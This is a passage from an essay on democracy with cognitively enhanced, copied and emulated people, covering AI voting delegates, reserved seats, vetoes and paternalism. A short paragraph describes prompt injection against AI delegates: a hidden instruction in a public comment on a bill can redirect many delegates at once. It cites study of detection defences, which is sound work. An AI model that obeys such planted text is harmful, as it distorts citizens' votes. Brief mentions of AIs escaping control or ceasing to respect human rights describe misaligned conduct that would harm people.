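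Jefferson and colleagues object to enhancing only the leaders because voters would still have to elect them. They cite an old finding that voters may be put off by candidates whose IQ is more than about 20 points above their own. The public would also have to watch the leaders for corruption, which is itself demanding work.

### Citizens who refuse

Both arguments make enhancement look like a civic duty, which could be awkward for anyone who declines it. Danaher denies that his proposal would coerce people. Under the definition he uses, coercion requires a credible threat to make someone worse off than they already are unless they comply. A drug company that charges a dying patient for a cure is making an offer rather than a threat, because a patient who refuses is no worse off than before. Danaher thinks enhancement is like the cure because the gap between experts and citizens already exists.

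That may be a fair description of the first people offered a treatment. But suppose an unenhanced woman can follow the ballot in 2040, and by 2060 most voters are enhanced and parliament has rewritten the ballot for them, so she can no longer follow it. Other people have made her worse off. If parliament did this to push her into treatment, it would be coercing her by Danaher's definition. Enhancement remains an offer only while people who decline it can still take part in politics. Danaher also suggests that some compulsion might be acceptable, as it is with schooling. Schooling, however, applies mainly to children and does not require adults to accept a change to their brains.

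Jefferson and colleagues want citizens to tolerate people who refuse enhancement, but think their reasons matter. In their view, someone who turns down a clearly safe treatment without an intelligible, principled reason is partly responsible for the resulting disadvantages. If refusing showed that they did not take their civic duties seriously, others might criticise them as they criticise people who vote without informing themselves. Criticising people is compatible with giving them equal votes, but penalising them would require an official to decide which reasons were frivolous. The people in Bognar's scenario who distrust the companies selling enhancement would be a hard case, because they might be right.

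Jefferson and colleagues also recognise objections to any state promotion of enhancement. People disagree about what counts as a civic virtue, citizens may have a right to refuse interference with their bodies, and governments may promote the wrong treatments. A state could meet some of these objections by paying for enhancement without requiring it. It would then have to keep voting simple enough for unenhanced adults, even if the enhanced majority found it childish.

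### Copies, merged minds and fast minds

One person, one vote works because people are easy to count and reproduce slowly. Neither would be true of emulated people. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 voters, the mayor is about to win re-election by 5,300 votes to 4,700. The night before the election, an emulated voter who supports the challenger makes 1,000 copies of herself. If every copy votes, the challenger wins by 5,700 to 5,300. A national election would not be much safer, since 20 doublings turn one person into just over a million.

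Denying the copies a vote would be hard to justify if they are conscious. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warn that it could be disastrous to ignore the interests of mass-produced digital minds, or to respect them so naively that humanity suffers. Blodgett-Ford doubts that anyone would make copies just to win an election. The copies would presumably have rights, so the original could not delete them and would have to live alongside them, and they might change their opinions as their lives diverged. This would deter people somewhat, but the copies could agree in advance to shut down after polling day.

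Blodgett-Ford suggests that copies completely controlled by one mind should share a single vote. The other rules in the table are reconstructions, applied to the emulated voter and her 1,000 copies.

| Rule | Votes in this election | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every conscious person votes at once | 1,001 | Copying can decide elections |
| Copies share the original's vote for ever | 1 | People who have become quite different still have a thousandth of a vote each |
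| Copies wait 18 years | 1 | They all gain the vote eventually |
| Copying requires a public licence, and licensed copies vote | 1, if she had no licence | The majority controls who may reproduce |
| Copies under one mind's control share a vote, and others vote separately | 1 or 1,001 | Control is hard to detect |

Two reasons for giving everyone a vote lead to different conclusions about copied people. If people vote because each has a claim to be heard, a woman and her 1,000 conscious copies have 1,001 claims. But if the reason is that many independent judgements are more reliable than a few, a new copy adds almost nothing, since she will make the same mistakes as the original. A waiting period before copies can vote makes sense on both views, because copies become more independent as they live separate lives. The wait would have to be measured in calendar years, because otherwise a copy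 running ten times as fast as a biological brain could claim 18 years' experience in less than two.

A waiting period would not be enough without a limit on copying, because a patient group could still outnumber everyone else within a generation. A limit on copying would interfere in reproduction, which Bailey opposes. But unlimited copying could reduce other people's political power to nothing, whereas one family's choice of children hardly affects it.

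Merged minds create the opposite problem. Blodgett-Ford imagines people linked into a shared consciousness, who might have no vote, one vote or a vote for each member. A dozen people who shared one vote would lose eleven by linking. If they kept all twelve, a dominant member could control those votes and would have a motive to recruit more people. One possible rule is that members who could disconnect for the day and disagree would vote individually, while a group that could not would vote as one. Some groups might prefer a single vote anyway, to avoid division. When Indigenous Canadians briefly had the vote, for example, party politics split communities whose chiefs had settled differences by consensus.

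To someone who thinks a thousand times faster than other people, a four-year term would feel like 4,000 years, and the electoral calendar would seem absurd. Blodgett-Ford wants such people to have a say in how often elections take place, but very frequent elections would exhaust everyone else. Fast thinkers would also have an advantage in campaigns, because the last week before a vote would give them the equivalent of about 19 years to prepare arguments. The law could reduce this advantage a little by requiring a long interval between the last change to a proposal and the vote, so that slower people had time to reply.

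### AI advisers and digital twins

An AI adviser might narrow the gap in political understanding without altering anyone's brain. It could explain a bill in plain language, point out who would gain and lose, and answer questions for as long as the voter liked. For parents who cannot follow the reports on schools, it might do as much good as Danaher's enhancement. Enhanced people would have advisers too, and might use them better, but a voter who understands the choice does not have to understand it as well as the cleverest person in the country.

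In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines giving each citizen an AI delegate that is trained to reflect their opinions and votes on every piece of legislation. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their delegates and step in on particular issues. *Habermolt* (2026) concerns AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Such delegates are acceptable only if they can predict what the people they represent would choose.

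Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The team trained six language models on some of these choices to produce "digital twins" of the volunteers, then tested how well the twins predicted choices left out of the training. The twins tended to be more accurate than a rule that assumed people on the left always preferred Lula's policies and people on the right Bolsonaro's. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

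*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less encouraging results from comparing twins' answers with those of the real people in a large, fairly representative sample. The twins were barely better than a basic language model at predicting whether someone would agree with a policy. The two results are compatible, because a twin can beat a crude party-line rule without gaining much from information about its owner. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If better models had the same bias, delegates would serve poorer and less educated citizens worst, and these might include many of the unenhanced.

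Twins did better at predicting the preferences of whole populations. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding their predictions to a random sample of people gave a more accurate estimate than the sample alone. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but only if they do not lean in one direction. Suppose that 55 per cent of citizens oppose a bill to reserve public office for the enhanced. If twins misjudge one owner in five on each side, the recorded opposition is

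0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53, or 53 per cent,

and the bill still fails. If only the opponents' twins make mistakes, the opposition falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 44 per cent and the bill passes. Biases of this kind are a real possibility, since *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* warns that twins may favour technology and AI more than their owners do.

Delegates could also be manipulated. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that changes how an AI system behaves, for example by hiding an instruction in a public comment on a bill. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to study how such attacks could amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect a consensus. He also studied defences, including software that detects the attacks. If millions of delegates used the same model, one successful attack might affect them all, and enhanced attackers would presumably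 be better at devising one.

Lavi worries about privacy, but more about power. A central organisation would have to build the system, and its leaders would then have to give up power to it. Lavi accepts that people who work to gain power seldom want to give it up, and argues only that the system is worth developing in case somebody does.

Dependence is a slower danger. A twin learns from its owner's choices, so if the owner stops choosing, the twin has to rely on old evidence, and after ten years it may be voting for opinions its owner no longer has. The owner may also gradually adopt whatever an AI adviser recommends. A test would then show close agreement between them, but because the person was following the AI. Sahoo's argument that people lose abilities they never use also applies. A constitution could let AI delegates vote on minor bills and require citizens to vote in person at elections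 and on constitutional changes. Advisers that leave the vote to the citizen are safer still, especially if people can compare several from rival suppliers.

### Equal votes, unequal influence

Even if everyone understands the ballot, some people will have more influence over what others think of it. Suppose the enhanced are a tenth of the electorate, all vote the same way on an issue, and win over one in nine of the remaining voters. This doubles the votes for their side, even though each enhanced person still casts only one vote.

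Jefferson and colleagues consider the possibility that an enhanced group would use its political knowledge to lobby for itself. They reply that the state could distribute enhancement more evenly, and that a well-informed group often helps others when it pursues its own interests, for instance by campaigning for better economic management. This answer is good only where the two groups' interests overlap. They might conflict over the price of enhancement or the wages of unenhanced workers, and the unenhanced would most need their votes on such issues.

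Control over the agenda can matter as much as persuasion. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three budgets in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A chair who wants A can hold the first vote between B and C, which B wins, and then put A against B. A chair who wants B can start with A against C, which C wins, and then put B against C. The chair can therefore choose the budget even when every citizen votes honestly and every vote counts equally. An unenhanced chair could do this too, though an enhanced one would probably find more opportunities.

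A democracy that gave enhanced and unenhanced people equal votes would also have to share control of the agenda between them. Randomly chosen citizens could decide which options reach the ballot and in what order, and public funding could give each side similar campaign resources. Neither measure would make unenhanced speakers as persuasive as enhanced ones. If the unenhanced kept voting for policies they later regretted, they would have a reason to ask for more than an equal vote, such as reserved seats or a veto.

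## Could federal designs and reserved seats protect the unenhanced?

Unenhanced people who kept losing votes to an enhanced majority could ask for self-government in a territory or community where most of the majority's laws did not apply. Or they could stay in a common state and ask for a share of power that did not depend on winning elections, such as reserved seats or a veto. Several writers have sketched how different kinds of people might live apart, but how the enhanced and unenhanced might share power has to be inferred from countries divided by language or ancestry.

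### Living apart under common rules

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for letting communities set their own rules in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that anyone can create a world by thinking of it, and that its inhabitants can leave for any other world they prefer. A world lasts only if nobody in it can think of a better one that would accept them. Nobody could exploit its members for long, because they would leave. Nozick thinks the nearest real equivalent is a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and leaves them free to form communities with their own rules. Under such a state, one community could ban enhancement and another could require it. Nozick didn't pick a single pattern for society because, even if one ideal society existed, he thought it "enormously unlikely" that anybody could design it, as quoted in Essential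 Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023).

Communities are harder to leave in practice than in theory. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) points out that moving is expensive and that people need information about where to go. It also notes that communities affect one another, so somebody has to settle their disputes.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a similar arrangement after superintelligence in a scenario he calls a libertarian utopia. Machine zones consist of factories and computers run by superintelligent AIs. In mixed zones, ordinary humans live among robots, uploaded minds and people with technologically upgraded bodies. Human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine with human-level general intelligence. People there live much as they do now, but they are richer and healthier, and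 have little idea what the cleverer minds elsewhere are doing. The human-only zones exist because groups of humans agreed early on never to sell their land to non-humans, and because the AIs respect property rights.

Tegmark gives several reasons why this might not last. The AIs do not need humans for anything, so it is unclear why they should go on respecting human property. Even if they did, they could persuade people to sell. A parent might give up land to save a sick child, and a well-run political campaign might get the ban on sales lifted. Even without any interference, falling birth rates could empty the zones within a few thousand years. He offers the scenario as one of twelve for readers to compare and does not recommend it.

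The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly makes a case for separation in *Creating Future People* (2024). He argues that repeated genetic enhancement might leave people too different to "live together productively". He opposes banning enhancement to prevent this, because a worldwide ban would require something close to a police state. He thinks it more plausible that different kinds of people would choose to form separate political communities, especially if a shared welfare system made one group pay for the other. Bognar also mentions separation as a possibility if conflict became unmanageable.

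Nozick's communities treat people well because members can easily leave, whereas Anomaly says that small, decentralised communities tend to be stable only when entering and leaving are difficult. He is willing to accept this difficulty to avoid violence. But if leaving is difficult, leaders can treat members badly without losing them. An unenhanced community would need strict limits on entry, since a few thousand enhanced settlers might soon own most of it, but very few limits on leaving.

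Bailey offers the Amish as a model for refusing enhancement, and they are the closest existing example of a community that limits technology. About 400,000 of them live in North America, and their numbers have roughly doubled every 20 years, mainly because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. The Amish have no territory or army, and depend on exemptions from other people's laws. Congress excused self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14.

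An unenhanced community could not count on the same treatment. The Court relied on three centuries of Amish religious practice and said that a merely philosophical or personal rejection of modern life would not have been enough. People who refused a brain implant because they distrusted the manufacturer would probably not qualify. The Amish have also never had to live beside neighbours with much greater mental abilities. They show that a community can refuse technology and still grow if a more powerful society leaves it alone.

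### Where separation stops working

A border offers little protection against an engineered virus or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. Suppose there are 50 self-governing communities, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of causing a disaster that reaches all the others. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in a decade is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 per cent.

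The figures are invented, but they show why a community that ran no risks itself would still want a say over its neighbours' laboratories. Common rules on biological and AI research would require inspectors who had the right to enter every community and understood the research they were inspecting. A federation that began with a minimal central government would therefore need a stronger one, quite possibly staffed by enhanced people. A world government formed by an AGI project could enforce such rules, but people would have nowhere to go to escape it.

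Separation would not end dependence on the enhanced either. Tegmark's human-only zones are fairly safe from it because they use only technologies that their inhabitants can understand and reproduce, but they have to do without all others, which might include the best medicines. If a zone imported medicines it could not make, the supplier could win almost any dispute by threatening to stop deliveries. Stockpiles and competing suppliers would reduce that power. A right to manufacture essential drugs locally would reduce it further, if unenhanced chemists could follow the instructions.

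Defence is harder, because an unenhanced territory might be unable to resist an enhanced one however much it spent. Its safety would then depend on other enhanced powers. Small countries have survived between larger ones that did not want each other to take them, and an unenhanced territory might survive in the same way if there were several rival enhanced states. Tegmark doubts that a balance among superintelligences would hold for thousands of years. A balance lasting a few decades is easier to imagine, but the territory would have little influence over when it ended.

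Taxes to fund this protection might be a burden. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* sets out the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that even a minimal state must collect taxes, which could choke off communities that produce little surplus. Unenhanced communities would probably be among them, unless they paid in land or the enhanced paid for them.

### Children and the right to leave

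Adults who join a restrictive community have chosen it, but their children have not. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the possibility that parents in an isolated community might educate their children so poorly that the children never learned of other ways to live and could not cope with them. The minimal state would protect the children's right to leave, but they could not really use it. Similarly, in his partial dissent in *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas argued that the courts should ask the children themselves, because a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition.

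Enhancement makes this problem worse because some methods work only before birth. A young woman who leaves an Amish farm at 18 can still finish her education. If she left an unenhanced community at the same age, she would be too old for embryo editing. Unless there were treatments that worked in adults, she would be at a permanent disadvantage in the enhanced world. Her parents could reply that embryo editing is also irreversible, and that under Tegmark's rules an edited child could never live in a human-only zone.

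A federation could require every community to teach children about the other communities, let them spend time elsewhere before adulthood, and pay for any treatment that would still work when they came of age. It could also guarantee that people who accepted an implant could return to visit their families. Without that guarantee, leaving could mean losing everyone they knew, which would deter many people who were legally free to go.

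Leaving works differently for an emulated person, because the owner of the computer could let one copy go and keep another running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might have a right to leave certain conditions permanently, backed by a ban on reloading saved copies that had objected to being reloaded. Tegmark describes a world without such a right, where property is the only protected principle and a psychopath could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. A federation that admitted digital people would therefore have to inspect what happened inside its members' computers, which is much more intrusive than guarding a road out of town.

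### Vetoes in a legislature of 100

If separation cannot protect the unenhanced from shared dangers, they still need a voice in common decisions. Arend Lijphart, a leading theorist of power-sharing, studied how countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium stayed democratic despite deep divisions. He identified four main elements of power-sharing: the leaders of all the main groups govern in a broad coalition, each group can veto decisions that affect its vital interests, seats and public jobs follow each group's share of the population, and each group runs its own affairs, such as schooling.

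A concurrent majority is a strong form of veto, under which a law passes only if a majority within each recognised group accepts it. To see what this would change, suppose a legislature has 100 seats, and the unenhanced start with 80 and fall to 20 as more people enhance themselves. Suppose also that everyone votes and each group votes as a bloc. An ordinary law needs 51 votes, and a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds, or 67.

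| Unenhanced seats | Who can pass an ordinary law alone | Who can amend the constitution alone | Votes a law needs under a concurrent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Unenhanced | Unenhanced | 41 unenhanced and 11 enhanced |
| 66 | Unenhanced | Neither | 34 unenhanced and 18 enhanced |
| 50 | Neither | Neither | 26 unenhanced and 26 enhanced |
| 49 | Enhanced | Neither | 25 unenhanced and 26 enhanced |
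| 34 | Enhanced | Neither | 18 unenhanced and 34 enhanced |
| 33 | Enhanced | Enhanced | 17 unenhanced and 34 enhanced |
| 20 | Enhanced | Enhanced | 11 unenhanced and 41 enhanced |

In a 100-seat legislature, the unenhanced need 51 seats to pass ordinary laws on their own, 50 to block them, and 34 to block amendments. Under a concurrent-majority rule, they can block any law with only 20 seats, because a law also needs the support of a majority of their members, which is 11.

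The most important date for the unenhanced is when they fall below 67 seats, because after that they can no longer write protections into the constitution without anyone else's consent. If they lost five seats at each four-yearly election, they would fall to 65 after 12 years, lose their ordinary majority after 24 and lose their power to block amendments after 40. If they waited until they were outvoted to seek a veto, they would need the enhanced to agree to it.

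The veto must also apply to any attempt to repeal it. Otherwise, once the enhanced held 67 seats, they could abolish the concurrent-majority requirement by an ordinary amendment and then pass whatever they liked.

A second chamber divided equally between the groups is a much weaker protection than a concurrent majority. If it had 50 members from each group, the enhanced would need only one unenhanced defector to reach 51 votes, whereas a concurrent majority would require 26 of the 50 unenhanced members. Defections are a serious risk when one side is better at persuasion, and enhancement itself could be a tempting bribe. Members might therefore have to give up their reserved seats if they accepted enhancement during their term.

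Either group can veto something the country badly needs. If a bill needs a majority of each group, ten of the 20 unenhanced members can defeat one that the other 90 members support, such as an urgent limit on home gene-editing kits. Earlier, when the enhanced held only 20 seats, ten of them could have blocked a tax to pay for other people's treatment. The American politician John C. Calhoun developed the theory of the concurrent majority in the 1840s to protect the slaveholding South.

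Giving a veto only to the unenhanced would avoid some of this, but it assumes that only they are ever in danger. Bognar points out that the unenhanced might come to dominate through politicians who exploit distrust of elites, and that the enhanced could become the oppressed group. A narrower veto for both groups seems better. It could cover voting rights, compulsory treatment and the borders of self-governing communities, while ordinary majorities decided everything else. In an emergency, a simple majority could pass a measure that would lapse after 90 days unless both groups renewed it. A court would need the power to stop the majority from passing the same measure again under a new name.

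Lijphart thought power-sharing was most likely to succeed if no group had a solid majority and economic differences between the groups were small. A country with 80 enhanced members and 20 unenhanced ones would probably meet neither condition. Power-sharing would have a better chance with several groups, divided by kind or degree of enhancement, because the current majority might later need the unenhanced as allies.

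### New Zealand's reserved seats

New Zealand has reserved seats for its Indigenous Māori people since 1867, so it is a good test of how long such a guarantee can last. NZHistory's *Early elections* explains that voters needed individual title to land, which excluded most Māori because they held land communally. Settlers also feared being outvoted in many North Island districts if large numbers of Māori enrolled. Parliament created four Māori seats alongside 72 for Europeans, although the Māori population would have justified 14 to 16, and it intended the arrangement to last only five years.

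New Zealand's Maori seats survived, but for over a century there were only four. NZ Initiative's *Maori Seats in Parliament* records that the number rose to five in 1996, six in 1999 and seven in 2002, after a formula began to link it to enrolment. Seven seats in today's 130-seat parliament are 5.4 per cent of the total, almost exactly the share that four seats represented in 1867. A reserved share can therefore limit a group's representation as well as guarantee it. The unenhanced would be unwise to accept a fixed number of seats while they were still numerous enough to win more.

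Ordinary elections have brought more Māori into parliament than the reserved seats have. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) counts 36 MPs of Māori descent, about 27 per cent of the House, on preliminary results from the November 2026 election. At most seven of them hold reserved seats, so at least 29 entered by other routes. Proportional representation, which New Zealand adopted in 1996, helps because parties that want Māori votes have reason to put Māori candidates on their lists. The reserved seats serve a different purpose, since their holders answer only to voters on the Māori roll.

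Reserved seats can also affect who governs. In New Zealand, if a party wins more local seats than its share of the national vote entitles it to, it keeps the extra seats, which are called overhang seats. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, reports that Te Pāti Māori, which campaigns for Māori interests, won five seats, four of them overhang. The three parties of the outgoing right-wing coalition won 65 of 130 seats, exactly half. Without Te Pāti Māori's four overhang seats, they would have had a majority, with 65 of 126. But six of the coalition's own seats were also overhang, and with no overhang seats at all it would have had 59 of 120, less than half.

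This has strengthened demands to abolish the Māori seats. In *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*, Oliver (2026) reports that Seymour, the ACT party leader, calls the seats the immediate cause of the overhang and may push for a binding referendum, possibly in November 2027. His explanation is incomplete, because most of the overhang in the final count came from the National Party's victories in general electorates.

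A simple majority in New Zealand's parliament can abolish the Māori seats. Six provisions of the country's electoral law are entrenched, according to Te Ara's *Electoral boundary changes*, and changing them takes more than 75 per cent of MPs or a majority of voters in a referendum. The explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (Equal Protection of Māori Seats) Amendment Bill* (2023) says that this protection covers the general electorates but not the Māori ones.

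Even if the Māori seats were added to the protected list, a national referendum could still abolish them. The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained* notes that Māori are less than 20 per cent of the population, so other voters would largely decide the result. If Māori cast 18 per cent of the votes and nine in ten of them voted to keep the seats, abolition would still pass with the support of about 59 per cent of other voters. A shrinking unenhanced minority would be safe from such a vote only if ending its reserved seats required the consent of a majority of the unenhanced.

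### Belgium's brakes

Belgium comes closest to a working concurrent majority. Members of its federal parliament belong to a Dutch or French language group, and in the 150-seat lower house the Dutch-speaking group has about 90 members and the French-speaking one about 60. Ordinary laws need only a simple majority, but certain laws about the structure of the state need a majority in each group as well as two-thirds of all votes cast. If everyone voted, such a law would need 100 votes, including at least 46 from Dutch speakers and 31 from French speakers.

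For most other bills, the constitution provides an "alarm bell". If three-quarters of a language group sign a motion saying that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends the bill and sends it to the cabinet. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet must have equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers. It has 30 days to propose a solution, after which parliament can vote. The procedure delays a bill and forces the two sides to negotiate, but the majority can still pass it.

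French speakers would need about 45 signatures to trigger the alarm bell procedure. Parliamentary groups have used it only twice in more than half a century, in 1985 over a college in Limburg and in 2010 over an electoral district around Brussels. It may be rare because the threat is enough to make parties compromise, or because they settle disputes in the cabinet anyway. The record suggests that a minority with a strong procedural power won't necessarily use it on every bill.

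After the 2010 election, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government, partly because its language groups could not agree. Regional governments kept running much of the country, and a caretaker cabinet handled the rest. Such a delay would be more dangerous if the pending decision were whether to shut down a faulty AI system.

An alarm bell might suit the unenhanced better than a full veto. In the 100-seat legislature, 15 of their 20 members could stop a bill for 30 days, giving independent advisers time to explain it and the public time to notice. But Belgium's equal cabinet works partly because ministers from its two language groups are equally able. Unenhanced ministers with half the cabinet seats might still lose most of the arguments, so the unenhanced would want a full veto at least over bills that affect their basic rights.

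### People who change group

Reserved seats require a rule about who may vote for them. In New Zealand, people of Māori descent choose between the Māori roll and the general roll. Only voters on the Māori roll can vote for the Māori seats, although anybody can stand for them. About half of eligible Māori voters are on the Māori roll, and The Spinoff estimates that if the rest joined, the number of Māori seats would roughly double, to 13 or 14.

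Unlike ancestry, enhancement can change during a person's life. If people could declare themselves unenhanced, enhanced people could join the roll and take over the reserved seats. In a district where the unenhanced community's preferred candidate led by 30,000 votes to 20,000, the other candidate would win with the votes of 10,001 newcomers. Medical checks would stop this, but officials would have to examine voters' brains and genes. They would also have to decide whether a stroke patient with a memory implant was enhanced, and whether the answer changed if her memory ended up better than before the stroke.

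Belgium avoids some of this by sorting territories and politicians instead of citizens. It abolished its language census in 1961 and soon afterwards fixed the boundaries of its language areas by law. Members of parliament from bilingual Brussels join the group whose language they use first when they take their oath. A state could give reserved seats to districts where enhancement was rare, without testing anyone. Unenhanced people in other districts would have no reserved seats, and boundaries drawn in one decade might be badly out of date by the next.

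A choice of roll could work if changing it took time. Someone who accepted an enhancement might stay on the unenhanced roll for one more election, and someone joining that roll might have to wait two elections. These delays would make it harder to move voters between rolls for a single election. They would also give families with both enhanced and unenhanced members a little longer before the law put them in separate groups.

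### Who would umpire

All these arrangements need someone to decide whether a bill touches a protected right or a laboratory endangers its neighbours. A veto does little to protect the unenhanced if the enhanced can decide when it applies. In Nozick's framework, the minimal state makes these decisions. In Tegmark's scenario, the AIs keep to their own agreement, and humans have nobody else to turn to if the AIs break it.

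Belgium's Constitutional Court has six Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking judges. Its two presidents, one from each group, alternate yearly, and the one in office has the casting vote if the full court divides equally. A court of six enhanced and six unenhanced judges could copy this. The unenhanced judges could then outvote the enhanced ones in alternate years, provided they voted together. If enhanced judges regularly persuaded one of them, equal numbers would offer little protection. Independent AI auditors, like those suggested for checking a council, could test the enhanced judges' reasoning.

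New Zealand shows how vulnerable an umpire can be. The Waitangi Tribunal investigates claims that the government has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori, but most of its recommendations do not bind the government. Rātana (2026), in *What Māori policy will be on the table in coalition negotiations?*, reports that two of the parties negotiating to form the next government want to abolish the tribunal. ACT would first let it finish its historical work. New Zealand First would hand contemporary claims to Te Puni Kōkiri, a government department. The tribunal's best protection is currently the Opportunity Party, which holds the balance of power with seven seats and has ruled out supporting abolition. An umpire between the enhanced and the unenhanced should not depend on one small party for its survival. Its budget and appointments would need the same double consent as the rights it enforced.

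The enhanced and the unenhanced might also have no common umpire. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) asks whether humans and AI systems that counted as persons would share a constitution or deal with each other under something like a "law of peoples", John Rawls's name for principles governing relations between separate societies. The enhanced and the unenhanced might face the same choice. Separate societies can make treaties, but they usually enforce them by threatening to retaliate or withdraw cooperation. Unenhanced societies would have few such threats to make, so they would gain more from a shared constitution than the enhanced would.

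The hardest case for any umpire would be a claim that an unenhanced community had become dangerous. Anomaly warns that the unenhanced might get hold of technologies created by the enhanced without the foresight or patience to use them peacefully. If so, he thinks, the enhanced might force the unenhanced to enhance their children or prevent them from having any. The community would dispute the danger, and the evidence might be too technical for its members to assess. An umpire chosen by the enhanced alone could end the community's self-government just by finding that it was dangerous. A fairer procedure would let the community appoint its own experts and put the burden of proof on its accusers. It would also require the umpire to consider taking away the dangerous technology before allowing forced enhancement or limits on having children.

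## May the enhanced restrict the liberties of the unenhanced for their own good?

Anomaly imagines enhanced people restricting an unenhanced community out of fear, but they might also do so out of kindness. An enhanced judge who saw unenhanced neighbours sign ruinous contracts or refuse life-saving treatment could conclude that they needed guardians. This paternalism would not require a ruling council, because courts in many countries can already appoint one adult to manage another's affairs.

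### Wikler's argument

The bioethicist Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that enhanced people could be entitled to do this. His chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, compares ordinary adults of the future with people who have mild or moderate intellectual disabilities today. In the passages that Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes, he repeats a common observation that such people often do not seem dull to themselves on certain farms but do once they move to the city. Their minds have not changed. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and they can no longer manage safely without supervision. In steps, the argument is this:

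1. A society may limit the liberties of adults who cannot manage their own affairs, to protect them from serious harm.
2. Whether adults can manage depends partly on how demanding their society is.
3. An enhanced majority would arrange society to suit itself, which would make it more demanding.
4. The unenhanced have no right that would forbid the majority to do so.
5. So many adults who are competent today would become incompetent, and the enhanced could limit their liberties.

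Wikler asks whether people born smart through enhancement would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent, and he answers, "In a word: yes."

Most legal systems already act on step 1, and step 2 is widely accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, almost all writers on disability think that a person's impairment and environment both cause limitations, though they disagree about how much each contributes.

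Step 3 is less certain. One reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that the world is becoming harder to navigate, since someone from today stranded in the eighteenth century might go hungrier than someone from that century stranded in the present. Enhanced people could also design things that are easier to use, as satellite navigation has made it easier to cross an unfamiliar city. The difficulty would probably increase most where enhanced people bargain or compete with one another, because a seller can profit from terms that a buyer misreads.

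In step 4, which is the easiest to overlook, Wikler denies that everyone has a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people. He is probably right, since hardly anyone thinks cities must stay as simple as farms. But even if people have no right to a simple society, they may be owed something in return when others make society harder to live in.

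Wikler says that humane governments preserve as much free choice as they can while preventing serious or irreversible harm. His argument therefore supports restricting only those unenhanced people who cannot cope, and only in the matters they cannot cope with. A gain of 6 IQ points from embryo selection would hardly change what a society expects of its citizens, so it would not give the enhanced the authority to restrict the unenhanced. Wikler does ask whether people should always be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet", meaning that we object only because we would be the ones restricted.

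### A pension that became too complicated

Suppose a bookkeeper called Ines has $200,000 in retirement savings. She chooses among a few simple funds, which earn 4 per cent a year after inflation and charge 0.5 per cent. After 20 years she has

$200,000 × 1.035²⁰ ≈ $398,000.

Now suppose that most savers are enhanced. Regulators no longer require a one-page summary of fees, because so few people read it, and the simple funds close for lack of customers. Their replacements are contracts whose terms change every hour according to hundreds of conditions. Enhanced buyers spot the bad terms at once. Ines does not, and they cost her 5 per cent a year. Her investments still earn 4 per cent, so she loses 1 per cent a year and ends up with

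$200,000 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ $164,000.

Ines is as good with figures as ever. But a judge who compared the two results could reasonably decide that she was unable to manage her money, and appoint a guardian who would get her the $398,000. A law requiring every seller to offer one simple fund could achieve the same result and leave Ines in control of her savings. Her losses are a good reason to protect her from the market, but don't by themselves justify letting someone else decide for her.

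American securities law has long reserved most private investments for professionals, people with high incomes and people with more than $1 million in assets, on the theory that they can judge the risks or absorb a loss. Wealth is a poor measure of understanding, but the rule closes one market to most adults without declaring them incompetent or giving anyone else control of their money. An enhanced government could restrict unenhanced people in the same way, though if it closed enough markets, they would have little left to decide.

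### Fixed and relative thresholds

Thirty years before his chapter on enhancement, Wikler used the idea of an intelligence threshold to protect ordinary adults from control by cleverer ones. As Cofnas (2020) summarises the argument in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, every task requires a certain level of intelligence, and everyone above that level is competent at it, however much their intelligence differs. People of normal intelligence can perform the tasks that modern society sets, so a genius has no more right than anyone else to run other people's lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted this argument in 1986 and applied it to the "task" of living by one's own values.

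"Threshold" could mean at least three different tests. The table applies them to a person whose ability is 100 on an invented scale, while the ability required for ordinary life rises from 70 to 120 and average ability rises from 100 to 160.

| Test of competence | Today | Others enhanced, tasks unchanged | Others enhanced, tasks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of at least 70, permanently | Competent | Competent | Competent |
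| Able to do society's ordinary tasks | Competent | Competent | Incompetent |
| No more than 30 points below average | Competent | Incompetent | Incompetent |

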